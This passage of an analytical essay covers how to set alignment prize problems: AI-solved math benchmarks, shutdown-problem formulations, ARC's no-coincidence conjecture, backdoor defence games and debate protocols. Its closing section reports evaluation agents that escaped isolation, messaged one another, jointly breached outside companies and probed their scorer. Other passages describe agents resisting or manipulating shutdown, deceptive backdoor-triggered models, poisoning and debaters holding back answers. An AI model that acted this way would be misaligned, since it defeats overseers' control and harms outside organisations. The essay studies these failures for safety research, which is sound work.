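Bloom knows these problems as well as anyone, and he put all of them in the same top group. Yet one was solved on every attempt, once at a cost of $47, while dozens remained unsolved after repeated attempts. He chose them for interest as well as difficulty, so the list isn't a pure forecast. The results still show that a careful expert's judgment gives a sponsor little help in predicting which hard problem a machine will solve.

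The results went out of date within two months. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's own page, reports that by 29 October the number of problems solved by anyone had risen to 17, a quarter of the list. Many of the new solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

On 6 October, OpenAI published that release of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says that OpenAI had posed the model about 4,000 problems, and that an average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Getting 372 families from about 4,000 problems suggests a success rate near one in ten, although a family isn't the same as a problem and OpenAI chose which results to publish. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because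 of a sign error and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation when Techno-Science described the release in *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The rest still depend on human checking.

### What AI solvers change for a sponsor

Better solvers raise p₀ as well as p₁. Suppose better AI systems give the hard but reachable problem in the first table a 70% chance of being solved without the prize and an 80% chance with it. The gain falls from $2.5 million to $1 million, and the expected payout rises from $350,000 to $800,000. The net benefit of the prize therefore drops from $2.15 million to $200,000, even though the problem has become much more tractable.

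AI companies can't test their models on a newly written alignment problem until they have seen it. Publishing the problem may therefore raise the chance of a solution by most of the amount the sponsor expected from the prize money. For such a problem, p₀ should be the chance of a solution if the statement is published without a reward.

A difficulty estimate made a year before launch is nearly useless under these conditions. The sponsor should run the strongest models available to it on the final statement just before announcing the prize. Five attempts at $300 each cost $1,500, which is little next to a six-figure reward. If a model solves the problem, the sponsor has its answer and can choose a harder one. Failure is weaker evidence that the problem is hard enough, because companies keep their strongest models to themselves for a time. Neither Epoch AI nor any other outsider had access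 to the model that produced the October manuscripts.

The reward may also attract computation rather than the attention the sponsor hoped for. Rethink Priorities argued for a large prize partly on the grounds that brilliant newcomers would stay interested in alignment after the contest, but a contestant who gives the problem to a language model may learn very little about the field. If a problem needs a great deal of computing, the few companies that have it are likely to win. Quanta Magazine reported that OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* says they took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it. Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had been working on the same problem, alleged that OpenAI took ideas from their data and then spent about $15 million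 on computing, as Information Age reported in *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). OpenAI denies the allegations. If the figure is even roughly right, a $1 million prize can't explain why OpenAI made the effort.

A sponsor may get a correct proof without the understanding it wanted. Alpöge says he does not yet understand all the arguments in his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. International Business Times reported that James Maynard, a Fields Medal winner at Oxford, was "super excited" by the solution but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI. One mathematician who tried to read an October manuscript on one of his favourite problems told a colleague that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin.

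How much this matters depends on the sponsor's purpose. A sponsor who needs to know only whether a particular safety guarantee holds can use a proof that nobody has read, provided the checker is sound and the statement is the right one. But 17 million lines of code are of little use to a sponsor who hopes the proof will teach researchers how to design safer systems. That sponsor could reserve part of the prize for an explanation that other researchers can use, although experts would have to judge it. Writing such an explanation takes skill. Bloom, for instance, had to recast the disproof of Erdős's 1931 conjecture in terms of lattices before it seemed natural to him.

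Well-posed problems could also become more valuable if solving them is cheap. FrontierMath Erdős tests whether a model can solve problems, but Adamczewski and Bloom point out that finding the right question is the harder part of much mathematical research. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at about $10,000, based on the $300 budget and the 3% success rate. At that price, $1 million would pay for around 100 solutions if alignment problems are as hard as those on Bloom's list. Researchers could then try many definitions and keep the ones that lead to useful theorems.

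This is a good argument for spending money on problem statements, but a weaker one for attaching large rewards to them. If $10,000 of computing will solve a problem, the sponsor can buy the computing and skip the contest. Prizes are then best kept for problems that such attempts have failed to solve but that people still might.

Alignment may reach that position more slowly than number theory has. Bloom's conjectures could be stated in Lean using definitions from its mathematical library or short additions to them. For a theorem about agents that accept correction, the sponsor would probably have to write and test many of the definitions first.

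## Stability of the formal statement

New definitions can make a prize problem's formal statement unstable in two ways. A statement is stable in time if nobody needs to amend it while the prize is open, and stable under variation if reasonable changes to its definitions don't change the answer.

The Jacobian conjecture, an old question in algebra, has the first kind of stability but not the second. It concerns functions that move points in n-dimensional space using only addition and multiplication. According to the conjecture, such a function is reversible whenever its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much it stretches space near each point, is the same non-zero number everywhere. Alpöge found a function in three dimensions whose determinant is always −2 but which sends several points to the same place, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* explains.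 His example refutes the conjecture in every dimension above two and leaves it open in two. Whether a sponsor would now owe a prize therefore depends on whether the formal statement covered every dimension or only two.

The Navier–Stokes problem may turn out better. Scientific American wrote that OpenAI had solved the problem as written but not the version many experts imagine, which has no external force. If Alpöge and Buckmaster's later paper is right, both versions have the same answer. In late November, Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside the team had checked that claim.

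### What an amendment does to neutrality

An adjudicator can apply a fixed text without knowing who sent a submission, but a sponsor who changes the text partway through often knows who is close to winning.

The image problem required proofs for 94% of the photographs, with changes of up to 8 steps per colour value. Suppose one team has reached 93.6%, and another has reached 96% but only for changes of up to 6 steps. The sponsor then decides, for good technical reasons, that 6 steps is more realistic and lowers the limit. The second team wins at once, and the first has spent a year on a harder problem than it needed to. Outsiders can't tell whether the sponsor changed the limit to correct a mistake or to favour the second team.

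Leaving the text alone avoids this suspicion, but the sponsor may then have to pay for something it doesn't want. Sponsors often face this choice when a statement is unstable under variation, because entrants look for the reading that is easiest to satisfy.

### The shutdown problem

The shutdown problem, the subject of one of AI Alignment Awards' two 2022 contests, shows how much a problem's statement can change as researchers work on it. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person holding a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first sign of defection. A sufficiently intelligent system would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the system indifferent, so that it had no reason to interfere.

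Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turned the idea into a small mathematical model. An agent takes a first action, a. The programmers then press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent sees which. Finally, the agent takes a second action. The programmers have written a utility function N for the agent's normal work, which may contain mistakes, and a utility function S that rewards shutting down. The problem is to combine them into one utility function U that meets five conditions:

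- If the programmers press the button, the agent shuts down.
- The agent has no incentive to prevent them from pressing it.
- The agent has no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
- The agent builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, the agent maximises N.

The obvious design, which uses N if nobody presses the button and S if somebody does, can give the agent a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. If normal work is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 2, it will try to keep the button unpressed. If shutting down is worth 50, it may do something alarming so that the programmers press the button.

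Utility indifference corrects the imbalance with an extra term, f:

U = N if nobody presses the button, and U = S + f(a) if somebody does, where

f(a) = E[N | not pressed, a] − E[S | pressed, a].

Here E[N | not pressed, a] is the agent's expected value of N after action a if nobody presses the button. The extra term adjusts the value of shutdown to equal this figure. The agent therefore expects the same utility from a given first action whether or not anyone presses the button, so it chooses its first action as if nobody ever will.

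This breaks the condition on building other agents. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery on a construction site. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the project is worth 100 with software that ignores the button and 99.9 with software that obeys it, which takes a little longer to write. Suppose also that S is 0 if the machines stop when someone presses the button and −1,000 if they keep running. For the disobedient software, f is 100 − (−1,000) = 1,100, so after a press the agent gets −1,000 + 1,100 = 100. With the obedient software, it gets 99.9. The agent picks the disobedient software however large the penalty is, because f always cancels it.

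The formula also violates both conditions on influencing the button. In the paper's example, the agent is about to watch a coin toss, and N is worth 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent only watches, its expected utility is 5. It can also build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the average value of N in the unpressed case is 10, and the agent builds the arm. If someone else had built an arm that presses the button after heads, the agent would want to remove it.

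Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix the coin example, but they saw the failure with successors as central to the method. They also pointed out that nobody had defined shutdown for an agent halfway through constructing a building. Stopping the machinery immediately might endanger people nearby, while dismantling the building would keep parts of the agent running for days.

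Later researchers changed the problem as well as the proposed answers. Arbital's *Utility indifference* asks for an AI that wants to keep its switch working, even if it can modify itself. Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt defined shutdown instructability, which requires an agent to follow shutdown instructions without improperly influencing the person who gives them. Checking this requires a model of what that person knows and would choose, whereas the 2015 model includes only the probability that somebody presses the button.

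Thornley's prize-winning theorems led him to question whether the agent should have a utility function. The theorems assume, among other things, that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. He proposed dropping this condition. His agent prefers better outcomes to worse ones when shutdown comes at the same time in both, but has no preference between outcomes with different shutdown times. Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will take the first if it pays $1 more, but someone who can't rank them may still be undecided after the raise. Similarly, Thornley's agent would not give up even a little to delay its shutdown.

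Goldstein (2024) went further in *Shutdown-seeking AI* and proposed agents whose goal is to be shut down. The 2015 conditions rule out such an agent because it might manipulate people into pressing the button. Goldstein argues that this problem is not so serious, and that an agent of this kind that learned to escape human control would shut itself down instead of doing harm.

### What a prize on the 2015 wording would have paid for

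A sponsor who wanted to turn the five conditions into a prize in 2015 would first have had to decide what "no incentive" and "otherwise" mean. Several readings were reasonable, and they would have led to different winners.

| Reading of the conditions | What would have won |
|---|---|
| The agent shuts down when told to and never accepts a loss in its normal work to change the chance of a press | Utility indifference |
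| All five conditions, with N maximised exactly until someone presses the button | Nothing, or a short proof that the conditions conflict |
| All five conditions, with a limit on what the agent may spend on making successors obedient | Depends on the limit |
| Any agent, whether or not it has a utility function | Possibly Thornley's proposal |

Under the first reading, the sponsor would have owed the prize on the day it launched, because Soares and colleagues had already proved that a utility-indifferent agent will not accept a lower expected value of N, given that nobody presses the button, to change the chance of a press. The arm in the coin example passes this test because it raises that expected value from 5 to 10, so the sponsor would have paid for an agent that presses its own button after bad news.

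The second reading is impossible to satisfy. An agent that maximises N exactly must build disobedient machinery whenever obedient machinery requires slightly more resources. The paper notes this conflict. A sponsor could avoid it by allowing the agent to use some resources for obedience, but the 2015 text doesn't specify how much. Without a limit, the agent could use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

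The original wording therefore fails in both senses, and a sponsor would have had reason to amend it almost immediately. That doesn't make it a bad paper, since Soares and colleagues expected the eventual framework for corrigibility to look nothing like theirs. It is fine for a research problem to change as people learn from it.

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

ARC has published a much more exact statement, whose stability can be tested one clause at a time. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of the expected 10%, most mathematicians would look for an explanation, even one that fell short of a proof. ARC hopes that the behaviour of trained neural networks has explanations in this sense, and says it might change its research direction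 if the principle were false.

The conjecture, which appeared in 2025 in Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, applies this idea to reversible circuits. A reversible circuit takes a string of bits and returns a string of the same length, and no two inputs give the same output. Let C be a reversible circuit on 3n bits. Say that C has property Z if no input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is an algorithm V, the verifier, which receives C and an advice string π (here just a name for a string of bits), runs in polynomial time, and meets two conditions:

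- For every C with property Z, there is an advice string π, of length polynomial in the size of C, such that V(C, π) = 1, meaning that V accepts.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

"Polynomial" here means that the time or length grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. A random circuit has n² layers of n gates each. Each gate applies one of the 40,320 possible reversible operations on three bits, and the wires are assigned at random.

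A circuit with no special structure is extremely unlikely to have property Z. For n = 10, there are 2²⁰ inputs that end in ten zeros, or about a million. If the circuit scrambles them thoroughly, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should do so. The chance that none does is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or one in 10⁴⁴⁵. But a circuit that flips every bit has property Z, because it turns the final zeros into ones. The conjecture amounts to the claim that every circuit with property Z has some structure that explains it, and that this structure can be pointed out in a short advice string. ARC has some evidence for this. Eric Neyman, a researcher there, reports that small circuits chosen at random from those with property Z had a very obvious structure that explained it.

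### Changing one clause at a time

The choice of circuit matters a great deal, and ARC changed it twice. ARC first considered ordinary circuits that take n bits and return a single bit, where the coincidence was that the output is always 1. Many natural ways of drawing such circuits at random mostly produce circuits with a constant output, so there is nothing surprising to explain. Even with a better way of drawing them, V can ignore the advice, try a few inputs and accept if it sees only 1s. ARC's next version used circuits that take 2n bits and return n. This stopped V from succeeding by sampling but left the first problem, and ARC moved to reversible circuits to solve both. In *refuting NCP*, awestover, who had set out to refute the principle, later marked the first variants on the page as ones that "don't count". If the principle had been a prize problem, awestover's work on them would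 have lost its value when the wording changed.

ARC expects the exact distribution of random circuits not to matter much, provided they are deep enough to mix the bits well, but there are exceptions. Suppose a sponsor simplified the statement by allowing only Toffoli gates, which flip one bit if two others are both 1. Every circuit would then leave a string of zeros unchanged, so none would have property Z. V could meet both conditions by rejecting every circuit made only of Toffoli gates and accepting all others, without needing an explanation for any circuit.

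The 99% clause looks arbitrary, and one commenter asked why ARC chose it. Glauber De Bona asked whether it should refer only to circuits without property Z. Jacob Hilton of ARC was happy with either version, since he expects circuits with the property to be extremely rare. De Bona's *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* then showed that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture with 99% implies the version with any fixed percentage below 100%. De Bona considers the assumption reasonable but has not proved it. The verifier may also become much slower as the percentage rises.

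Requiring V to reject 100% of circuits without property Z, while still accepting every circuit with it, makes this a different question. ARC notes that such a V is possible only if NP = coNP. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and coNP is the class for which every "no" does. Whether a circuit has property Z is a coNP question, because a single input can show that it doesn't. Nobody knows a short way to confirm in every case that no such input exists.

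| Change | What happens to the question |
|---|---|
| One output bit, always 1 | Becomes trivial, or the coincidence is no longer surprising |
| Only Toffoli gates | Becomes trivial |
| Advice of nearly linear length | ARC expects the same answer |
| Another fixed percentage below 100% | Same answer, if De Bona's assumption holds |
| 100% of circuits without property Z | Becomes the question of whether NP = coNP |

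If NP equalled coNP, the original conjecture would be true. Every circuit with property Z would have a short, exact proof that it has the property, and V could accept only those proofs. But such a proof need not identify any structure that a researcher would recognise as a reason. A sponsor would have paid for a historic result in computer science and learned little about whether neural networks have explanations. Most complexity theorists think NP and coNP differ, so this is not the most likely way for the conjecture to be true. However, ARC thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for unsatisfying reasons than false for unsatisfying reasons.

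The same argument makes the conjecture very hard to disprove. A disproof would show that NP ≠ coNP, and therefore that P ≠ NP, which is a Millennium Prize Problem. The conjecture may also be impossible to prove. ARC thinks that if it is true, it is probably independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property Z by chance.

The wording is thus fairly stable under small changes, and ARC is free to revise it over time because there is no prize. ARC says it is "not wedded" to this formulation and would revise it if someone found a clever verifier that works by sampling. That policy is sensible for research, but a sponsor who had promised $1 million for solving the problem as published would owe the money to whoever found that verifier.

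### Remedies and their costs

A prize that paid for a disproof as well as a proof would have rewarded a researcher who found the conflict in the 2015 conditions. But, as with Snyder's impossibility proof, the sponsor may pay the full reward for a very short argument. The policy also helps only if researchers can find a proof or a disproof, and perhaps they can find neither for the no-coincidence conjecture. ARC thinks it is realistic to find a particular verifier that probably works, even if nobody can ever prove that it does. A sponsor could pay for such a verifier instead, but experts would have to decide what counts as "probably", so the prize would become a judged contest.

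Another safeguard is to write the problem in several forms and prove them equivalent before launch. If different-looking definitions lead to the same question, the answer is unlikely to depend on wording. The proofs can be a research project in themselves, as De Bona's partial result for a single number in a single clause suggests. Such proofs may not exist for the shutdown problem, because the proposed definitions differ on what a good agent does. In that case, the sponsor can list the versions separately and offer a reward for each, which means splitting the money or raising more.

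A machine-checked statement removes ambiguity in the wording, and software can confirm that an entrant has proved exactly that statement, as International Business Times reports two tools did for Alpöge's Riemann theorem. Formalisation also catches slips that readers miss. In a footnote to its article, ARC turns an ordinary circuit into a reversible one to argue that property Z is hard to decide. It concludes that the new circuit has the property exactly when some input makes the original output 1, but the construction actually gives the property exactly when no input does. The slip doesn't affect the conjecture, but a similar one in a winning condition could reverse who gets paid. The drawback of formalisation is the expert time needed to write the definitions.

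A trial period lets other people find such problems before the sponsor owes anyone money. Six researchers proposed a hypothesis about polynomials, relevant to cryptographic proofs, in a paper for STOC 2026, a leading theoretical computer science conference. Jin (2026) refuted it the same year in *Low-Norm Nullstellensatz Hypothesis for the AND Code is False*, using a core idea from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Lombardi (2026), apparently one of the six, submitted further counterexamples at the end of May. If a sponsor had fixed a prize on the hypothesis when the paper came out, the prize problem would have been settled within months.

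The trial delays the prize and needs its own rewards, because someone who spots an easy solution has a reason to keep quiet until launch. Suppose the prize is $1 million and they see a 10% chance that nobody else will report the flaw first. Waiting is worth about $100,000 to them, so a $5,000 bounty won't persuade them to report it. A larger bounty helps, and so does inviting many people to look, because each additional reader makes waiting riskier.

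Some mistakes will survive all of this, so the sponsor should publish a rule for amendments before anyone starts work. ARC's 2026 contest on white-box estimation also went through rule changes. A good rule would cover at least these points:

- Someone outside the organisation, who has not seen any submissions, decides whether a change is necessary.
- The sponsor publishes the old text, the new text and the reason for the change.
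- Each submission is subject to the text in force on the day the entrant filed it.
- Entrants may file a sealed, dated copy of unfinished work, so the sponsor can't amend the text just before someone submits and claim not to have known.

A sponsor that pays the full prize for a loophole and then corrects the problem statement may have to pay again for a solution to the new version. If it expects a 30% chance of one valid loophole claim on a $1 million prize, it should budget about $300,000 more or offer a smaller reward. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Rules* (2022) describe a cheaper arrangement, in which some counterexamples earn a small payment and the institute decides whether the problem has survived rewording. Mathematicians may accept that from an institution with a long record, but a new alignment sponsor would be asking entrants to trust it with the decision that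 matters most to them.

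## Closeness to threat models

A problem is close to a threat model when the assumptions linking its solution to the harm the sponsor wants to prevent are few and plausible. If one of these assumptions is false, even a perfectly worded problem can be solved on time, and the solution may be good mathematics, without making any AI system safer.

### Writing out the chain

A sponsor can estimate closeness in four steps:

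1. Name the threat model, including the system, the people who run it and the harm.
2. List the assumptions that lead from a solved problem to a lower chance of that harm.
3. Estimate the probability of each assumption, supposing that the ones before it hold.
4. Name a training or deployment decision that a solution would change.

The threat model behind the image problem was a monitor that a more capable model manages to fool. The probabilities below are invented.

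| Linking assumption | Probability |
|---|---|
| The winning method also works on models that read text and code | 60% |
| It stops attacks other than tiny changes to the input | 50% |
| It works on a model as large as the monitor at an acceptable cost | 70% |
| The company adopts it | 80% |
| The harm would have come through the monitor, and not through some other weakness | 70% |

Each assumption is at least 50% likely, but the chance that all five hold is only about 12%. This can determine whether the prize is worth offering. In the tractability example, the prize raised the chance of solving the hard but reachable problem by 25 percentage points. If the $10 million value of a solution assumes that all five assumptions hold, its expected value is only $1.2 million. The expected gain from the prize then falls to $300,000, which is less than the expected payout of $350,000.

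The 12% is rough. The true figure is 5% if every estimate in the table is ten points too high, and 24% if every one is ten points too low. A sponsor can't use numbers this rough to rank similar problems, but the table does show which assumption most needs work.

A sceptic can also make any project look hopeless by dividing it into enough steps, since ten steps at 80% each multiply to about 11%. The sponsor can guard against this by asking someone who hasn't seen the list of steps for a single overall probability. If that person says 40% and the product is 12%, either the list has overlapping steps or the solution could reduce risk by a route the list leaves out.

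The decision in the fourth step might be whether to let the more capable model act without a person approving each action. If the company would make the same choice whatever happened, a better monitor matters much less than one would estimate from the probabilities.

### Backdoor defence

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on particular inputs, called triggers. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked when a defender can recognise a trigger as it arrives. They turned the question into a game over a class F of functions that answer 0 or 1:

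- The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a function f from F and a distribution D of inputs.
- A random draw from D fixes the trigger, x*.
- The attacker chooses a second function, f*, also from F. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
- The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to tell which.

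The defender can read the whole function it receives and sample more inputs with that function's outputs. It has a chance because the trigger is random. An attacker who knew x* from the start could choose an f that already behaved oddly at x* and make f* by removing the oddity. The defender then could not tell which function was the original.

With unlimited computing, the defender's best chance of winning is

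max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) means a quantity proportional to dε, up to constant factors. Here d is the VC dimension of F, the largest number of inputs to which functions in F can give every possible combination of answers.

Suppose d is 100 and ε is one in a million. The defender samples just under 200,000 answers from the function and uses them to predict the answer on the suspicious input. The chance that at least one sample falls on an input the attacker changed is at most 20%, and otherwise the prediction nearly always matches f. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and raises the alarm if the result differs from the function's answer on the suspicious input. If d were a billion, the same defence would work only if the attacker were limited to changing well under one input in a billion.

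The prediction step can take exponential time. For defenders limited to polynomial time, Christiano and colleagues proved three main results:

- If a fast algorithm can learn F from examples, a fast defence exists.
- Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. The attacker can scramble f and f* so thoroughly that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing.
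- For decision trees of polynomial size and uniformly random inputs, there is a defence as fast as evaluating one tree.

A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf with an answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and that f* may differ from f on fewer than one input in 2⁴⁰. If the trigger's path to its leaf has length a in f and length b in f*, every input that matches the trigger on the bits checked also gets different answers from f and f*. These are at least one in 2ᵃ⁺ᵇ of all inputs, so a + b must be more than 40, and one of the two paths must check more than 20 bits. Fewer than one random input in 2,000 follows a path that long in f, so the long path is almost always in f*, and the defender only has to count the bits checked.

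ARC studied this game as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system cooperates when it detects signs of training and stops when they are missing. The worry, as Hilton (2024) explained in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, is that current training methods produce good behaviour on average but don't guarantee it in the worst case. In the analogy, D is the training data, f is a fully cooperative model, f* is the deceptive one, and x* is an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating.

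The formal problem differs most from the threat model in assuming that the trigger is random. A deceptive model's triggers arise from its architecture and training data, so the restriction that makes defence possible may not apply. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this flaw. They also find defences based on learning unsatisfying here, because a similar learning process produced the deception. They have more hope for what they call mechanistic defences, which examine how the function reaches its answer, as the decision-tree defence does.

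The impossibility result may be too pessimistic for the same threat model. A developer has the whole training record, and in the scrambled-circuit construction, a defender with the attacker's original secret key could easily find the trigger.

The answer changes again if the threat is an outsider who plants mislabelled examples in the training data. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such an attacker can't install a trigger rule that is too hard for a defender to reconstruct, because any training procedure that installs the rule from labelled examples also learns it, and a defender with as many labelled examples can rerun that procedure. In experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, when the secret rule was easy to learn, the attack succeeded and the defender could reconstruct the rule. When the rule was designed to be hard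 to learn, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance. But the defender needs examples of triggers, which a developer looking for undiscovered deception doesn't have.

Christiano and colleagues leave open whether there is an efficient defence for circuits of logarithmic depth, and this question would make a good formal statement. Researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can learn these circuits from examples, so a defence would probably have to work in some other way. Neither a yes nor a no would settle whether a developer should deploy a particular model. The sponsor would hope that the proof contained a mechanistic defence that researchers could adapt to neural networks, which would be a further step between the formal result and the threat model.

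The intended decision also affects which formal version is closest to the threat model. The defender in ARC's game raises an alarm, and somebody then has to block the input or investigate. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who repairs the answer without trying to detect the trigger, and who must do so using fewer resources than learning a clean function from scratch would take. A solution to that problem would be more useful to a company that can't refuse inputs.

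### Debate

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on work that people can't check directly. One system gives an answer, another disputes it, and a person judges. The debaters break the disputed claim into smaller claims, pick one, and repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough to judge. For example, the judge might only have to check which version of a software library a server runs, without reading the large program that depends on it.

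A dishonest debater can exploit this by breaking an easy question into hard ones, which is called the obfuscated-arguments problem. Suppose it claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when the number is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, so both debaters know the claim is false. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each contains no factor. At least one of these claims is wrong, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors, so the honest debater can only guess which claim to challenge.

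*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability. Alice must then choose a subclaim and predict whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She earns a reward only if she is right.

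Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither Alice nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so her average gain is zero (ignoring how the protocol weights different rounds). Hiding the flaw from Bob therefore doesn't help Alice if she can't find it either.

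Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Alice can get a positive average payoff against any Bob, provided she can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable. They also proved that for any Alice who often answers wrongly, there is a Bob who can keep her average payoff low using a limited amount of extra computing. If Alice commits to a strategy first and both then play nearly as well as they can, she answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε reflects how often the assumptions fail.

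In this theorem, an argument has stability ρ if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. In the paper's example, two-thirds of the published studies find that a drug works, and the argument that most studies support it has ρ = 4. A ten-step proof in which one wrong step ruins the conclusion has ρ = 10. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows like ρᵈ, where d is the number of rounds, so three rounds need on the order of 64 debates in the first case and 1,000 in the second. If Alice knows only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them even when they are correct, which makes it less useful but doesn't help a dishonest Alice.

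An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability, and three co-authors found and fixed the error. A sponsor who had copied the old definition into a prize would have had to amend the prize.

The route from this theorem to a safer system is unusually well documented. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case, meaning the evidence and reasoning a developer might one day give for believing that a particular use of a system is safe. Its threat model is an AI research agent that sabotages research inside an AI company, for example by producing false results. The argument has four links. The right-hand column gives related questions from the Alignment Project, a research fund of over £15 million led by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

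| Link | Support so far | Related open question |
|---|---|---|
| Training teaches the systems to debate nearly as well as possible | A proof that suitable debaters exist, but not that training finds them | Can a protocol stop a debater from holding back its best answers to avoid having them reinforced? |
| Good debating means mostly correct answers | The theorems, for stable arguments and reliable judges | Is there a better definition of stability? |
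| The system stays honest once deployed | A plan to keep training it during deployment | Can researchers find the situations in which a model would misbehave? |
| The deployment can tolerate some errors | An offline data centre that the company resets regularly | Can a method stop a model from exploiting its choice among equally good answers? |

The theorems mainly support the second link, and even that link still requires substantial assumptions. The proof's procedure for constructing Bob needs to know the correct answers, so nobody can run it. Bob's size also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. A developer therefore has to hope that ordinary training will find a smaller Bob that does the same job. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument on this basis, and they call the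 lack of a guarantee against held-back answers a major gap.

Correct answers may not be enough either. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) showed in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can win with a correct claim and still influence what the judge learns about something else by choosing which accurate-enough statements to make.

The questions on the Alignment Project's list that would be easiest to judge don't address the weakest part of the safety case. One is to prove that the exponential-time procedure used to construct Bob is necessary, or to find a counterexample. Mathematicians could judge an answer without much dispute, but it would strengthen the part of the safety case that already has the most support. The question about held-back answers matters more, but a sponsor would first have to define mathematically what it means for a trained system to hold back. AISI warns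 against reading the list's emphasis on debate as a ranking, since that emphasis largely reflects what its teams and collaborators have worked on.

A sponsor can sometimes bring a problem closer to the threat model by weakening one of its assumptions. A member of AISI's alignment team gave an example in a comment on AISI's research agenda. A protocol could assume that human judges are wrong on some small, unknown fraction of questions, instead of assuming that their errors are unbiased. It would then have to detect when those errors could change the answer, and report that it is uncertain. This problem is harder, but a sponsor can state it about as exactly as the original, and it requires less trust in the judges.

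### Which threat models count now

By 2026 sponsors could compare their threat models with real incidents. In July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The next month METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that many had joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, Anadolu Agency, 2026).

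These failures look quite different from the one in ARC's backdoor game, which concerns a single model that misbehaves on a tiny fraction of inputs. Many of OpenAI's agents worked together on one attack, and they didn't need a hidden trigger or a plan to wait until after training. On METR's account, an interest in the scoring was enough. AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* describes research on agents that exploit their rewards, which is closer to these incidents than either backdoor detection or debate.

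The incidents bear on the debate safety case because its fourth link relies on a data centre with no outside connection. A truly offline centre is much harder to escape than a badly configured test environment. But OpenAI also thought its agents were isolated, so a sponsor should have less confidence in that link until somebody has tested the isolation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes the related criticism that alignment researchers have tended to write safety cases as a justification after development, while engineers in safety-critical industries use them throughout a system's life.

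Prizes should also cover failures that no one has yet observed. A company whose agents have broken into another firm has strong reasons to fix the problem anyway, so p₀, the chance of a solution without the prize, is high. Recorded incidents also include only the failures that people noticed. A model that successfully deceived its developers would leave no incident report, so the lack of such reports is only weak evidence that deception isn't happening.

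Still, a sponsor shouldn't give every imaginable failure the same weight. It can ask for evidence of at least one early step in the failure, such as an experiment in which a model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. If nobody has seen any step in a trained system, the whole threat model is another linking assumption, and its probability belongs in the table with the others. A five-year prize should also address the systems companies may be using by the time it ends, which may fail in different ways from those of 2026.

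### When a distant problem is worth posing

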